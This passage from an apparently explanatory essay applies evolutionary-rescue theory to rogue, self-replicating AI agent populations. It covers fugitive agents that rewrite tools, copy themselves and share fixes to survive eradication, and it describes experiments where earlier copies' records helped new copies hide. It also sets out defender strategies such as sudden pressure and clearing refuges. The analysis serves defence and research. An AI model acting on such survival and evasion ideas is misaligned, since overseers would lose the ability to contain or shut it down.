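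This objection applies mainly to changes to the agent's weights. An agent can rewrite its tools, move to other computers or copy itself less often without changing what it is trying to achieve. The botnets that recovered did so through changes like these.

The objection also assumes that the agent has lasting goals. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that current AI systems do not, because their goals are narrow and depend on context, and that they have no desire for self-preservation. If he is right, an agent has no reason to protect its goals from change. But it also has little reason to redesign itself for survival, unless someone gives it a task that requires it to keep running.

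A fugitive AI may also lack the resources to design variants. Retraining a large model takes far more computing power than running it, and testing a new version against real defences could expose the fugitive. Lo and Zhao calculated when searching for variants justifies the resources it uses. In their example, generating even one variant per generation isn't worthwhile if it takes more than about three times the resources of a generation of learning. Their calculation assumes an agent that wants to conserve resources, but a population about to die out has little reason to save computing power.

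Fugitives may be able to adapt through changes that take fewer resources than retraining. In the Anthropic experiments described in the previous section, records from earlier copies substantially raised new copies' success rate without any retraining. So although the lack of resources is a good reason to doubt that fugitives will soon build better versions of themselves, it is a weaker reason to doubt that they will find new ways to hide.

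### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection. They vary, they keep traits from earlier versions and from other AIs, and some are more likely than others to spread. He therefore expected competition to favour selfish systems.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that many processes meet these minimal conditions without being very Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which rates evolution along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, changes are small and undirected, and individuals inherit traits only from their parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from one another, so traits pass between lines of descent.

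Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose which AI systems to develop and release, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. Breeders have produced many docile dogs, and people can likewise select for obedient AI. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no reason to expect selfish AI by default, even in a competitive market.

This argument depends on human control over reproduction, so it doesn't cover a rogue population. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision, could pose a grave danger. They add that such systems might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection.

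Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the same differences from biology are a reason for more concern. They expect AI that can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design to evolve faster than organisms that have to wait for useful mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues accept that AI's current ability to copy itself didn't come from evolution, but warn that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry still considers that prospect more distant than they do, but supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

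Both descriptions of AI evolution can be correct, because weak natural selection makes selfish traits less likely to evolve by accident without making a population easier to wipe out. A population of agents that diagnose problems, fix them and send the fixes to other copies is hardly Darwinian, but it is harder to eliminate than one that has to wait for mutations.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) raises the more basic problem of what counts as reproduction in AI. He considers whether humans and AI could together form a new kind of evolving individual, and distinguishes AI systems that replicate from those that persist without replicating and improve through retraining and updates. Improvement of this kind resembles Lamarckian inheritance because each version keeps what earlier versions acquired. He expects the boundary between evolution and design to remain blurred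 even for AI that replicates.

The original rescue formula can't describe a persistent system of this kind, because it is based on the number of births in which a mutation could occur. It would give a single long-lived agent no chance of rescue, however well the agent rewrote itself. These changes also aren't just plasticity, since any later copies of the agent would inherit them.

### Which rescue results still hold

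A population still needs an absolute fitness of at least 1 to sustain itself, however its variants arise. But defenders can no longer consider only variants that already exist or that rare errors could produce.

Sudden pressure should still work better than gradual pressure. AI agents' ability to redesign themselves strengthens the case for sudden pressure, because each intermediate measure gives them time and information. This ability also strengthens the case for clearing every refuge at once, because a refuge could give agents a safe place to design and test new versions.

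A second strike can still help, but the best time for it is harder to identify. In the cancer models, that time is near the population's low point, when few cells are left to mutate. But if a few agents can redesign themselves as well as many can, waiting for the low point gives them more time to do it, and their smaller number does little to reduce their chance of success. Defenders with two measures ready may therefore do better using both at once. Doctors often can't do this because of side effects, and defenders may not be able to either if both measures disrupt services people need.

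The formula for the critical rate fails for agents that design their own variants, because it assumes that genetic variance changes slowly or not at all. These agents can create useful variation when they need it, so their limit depends on how quickly they find solutions compared with how quickly defenders respond.

Population size also becomes a less reliable guide to extinction risk. In most of the biological models, a small population without standing variation is close to extinction. But if d stays constant in the strike example, even the last 100 copies have about a 37% chance of recovering, because they would take another 46 days to disappear.
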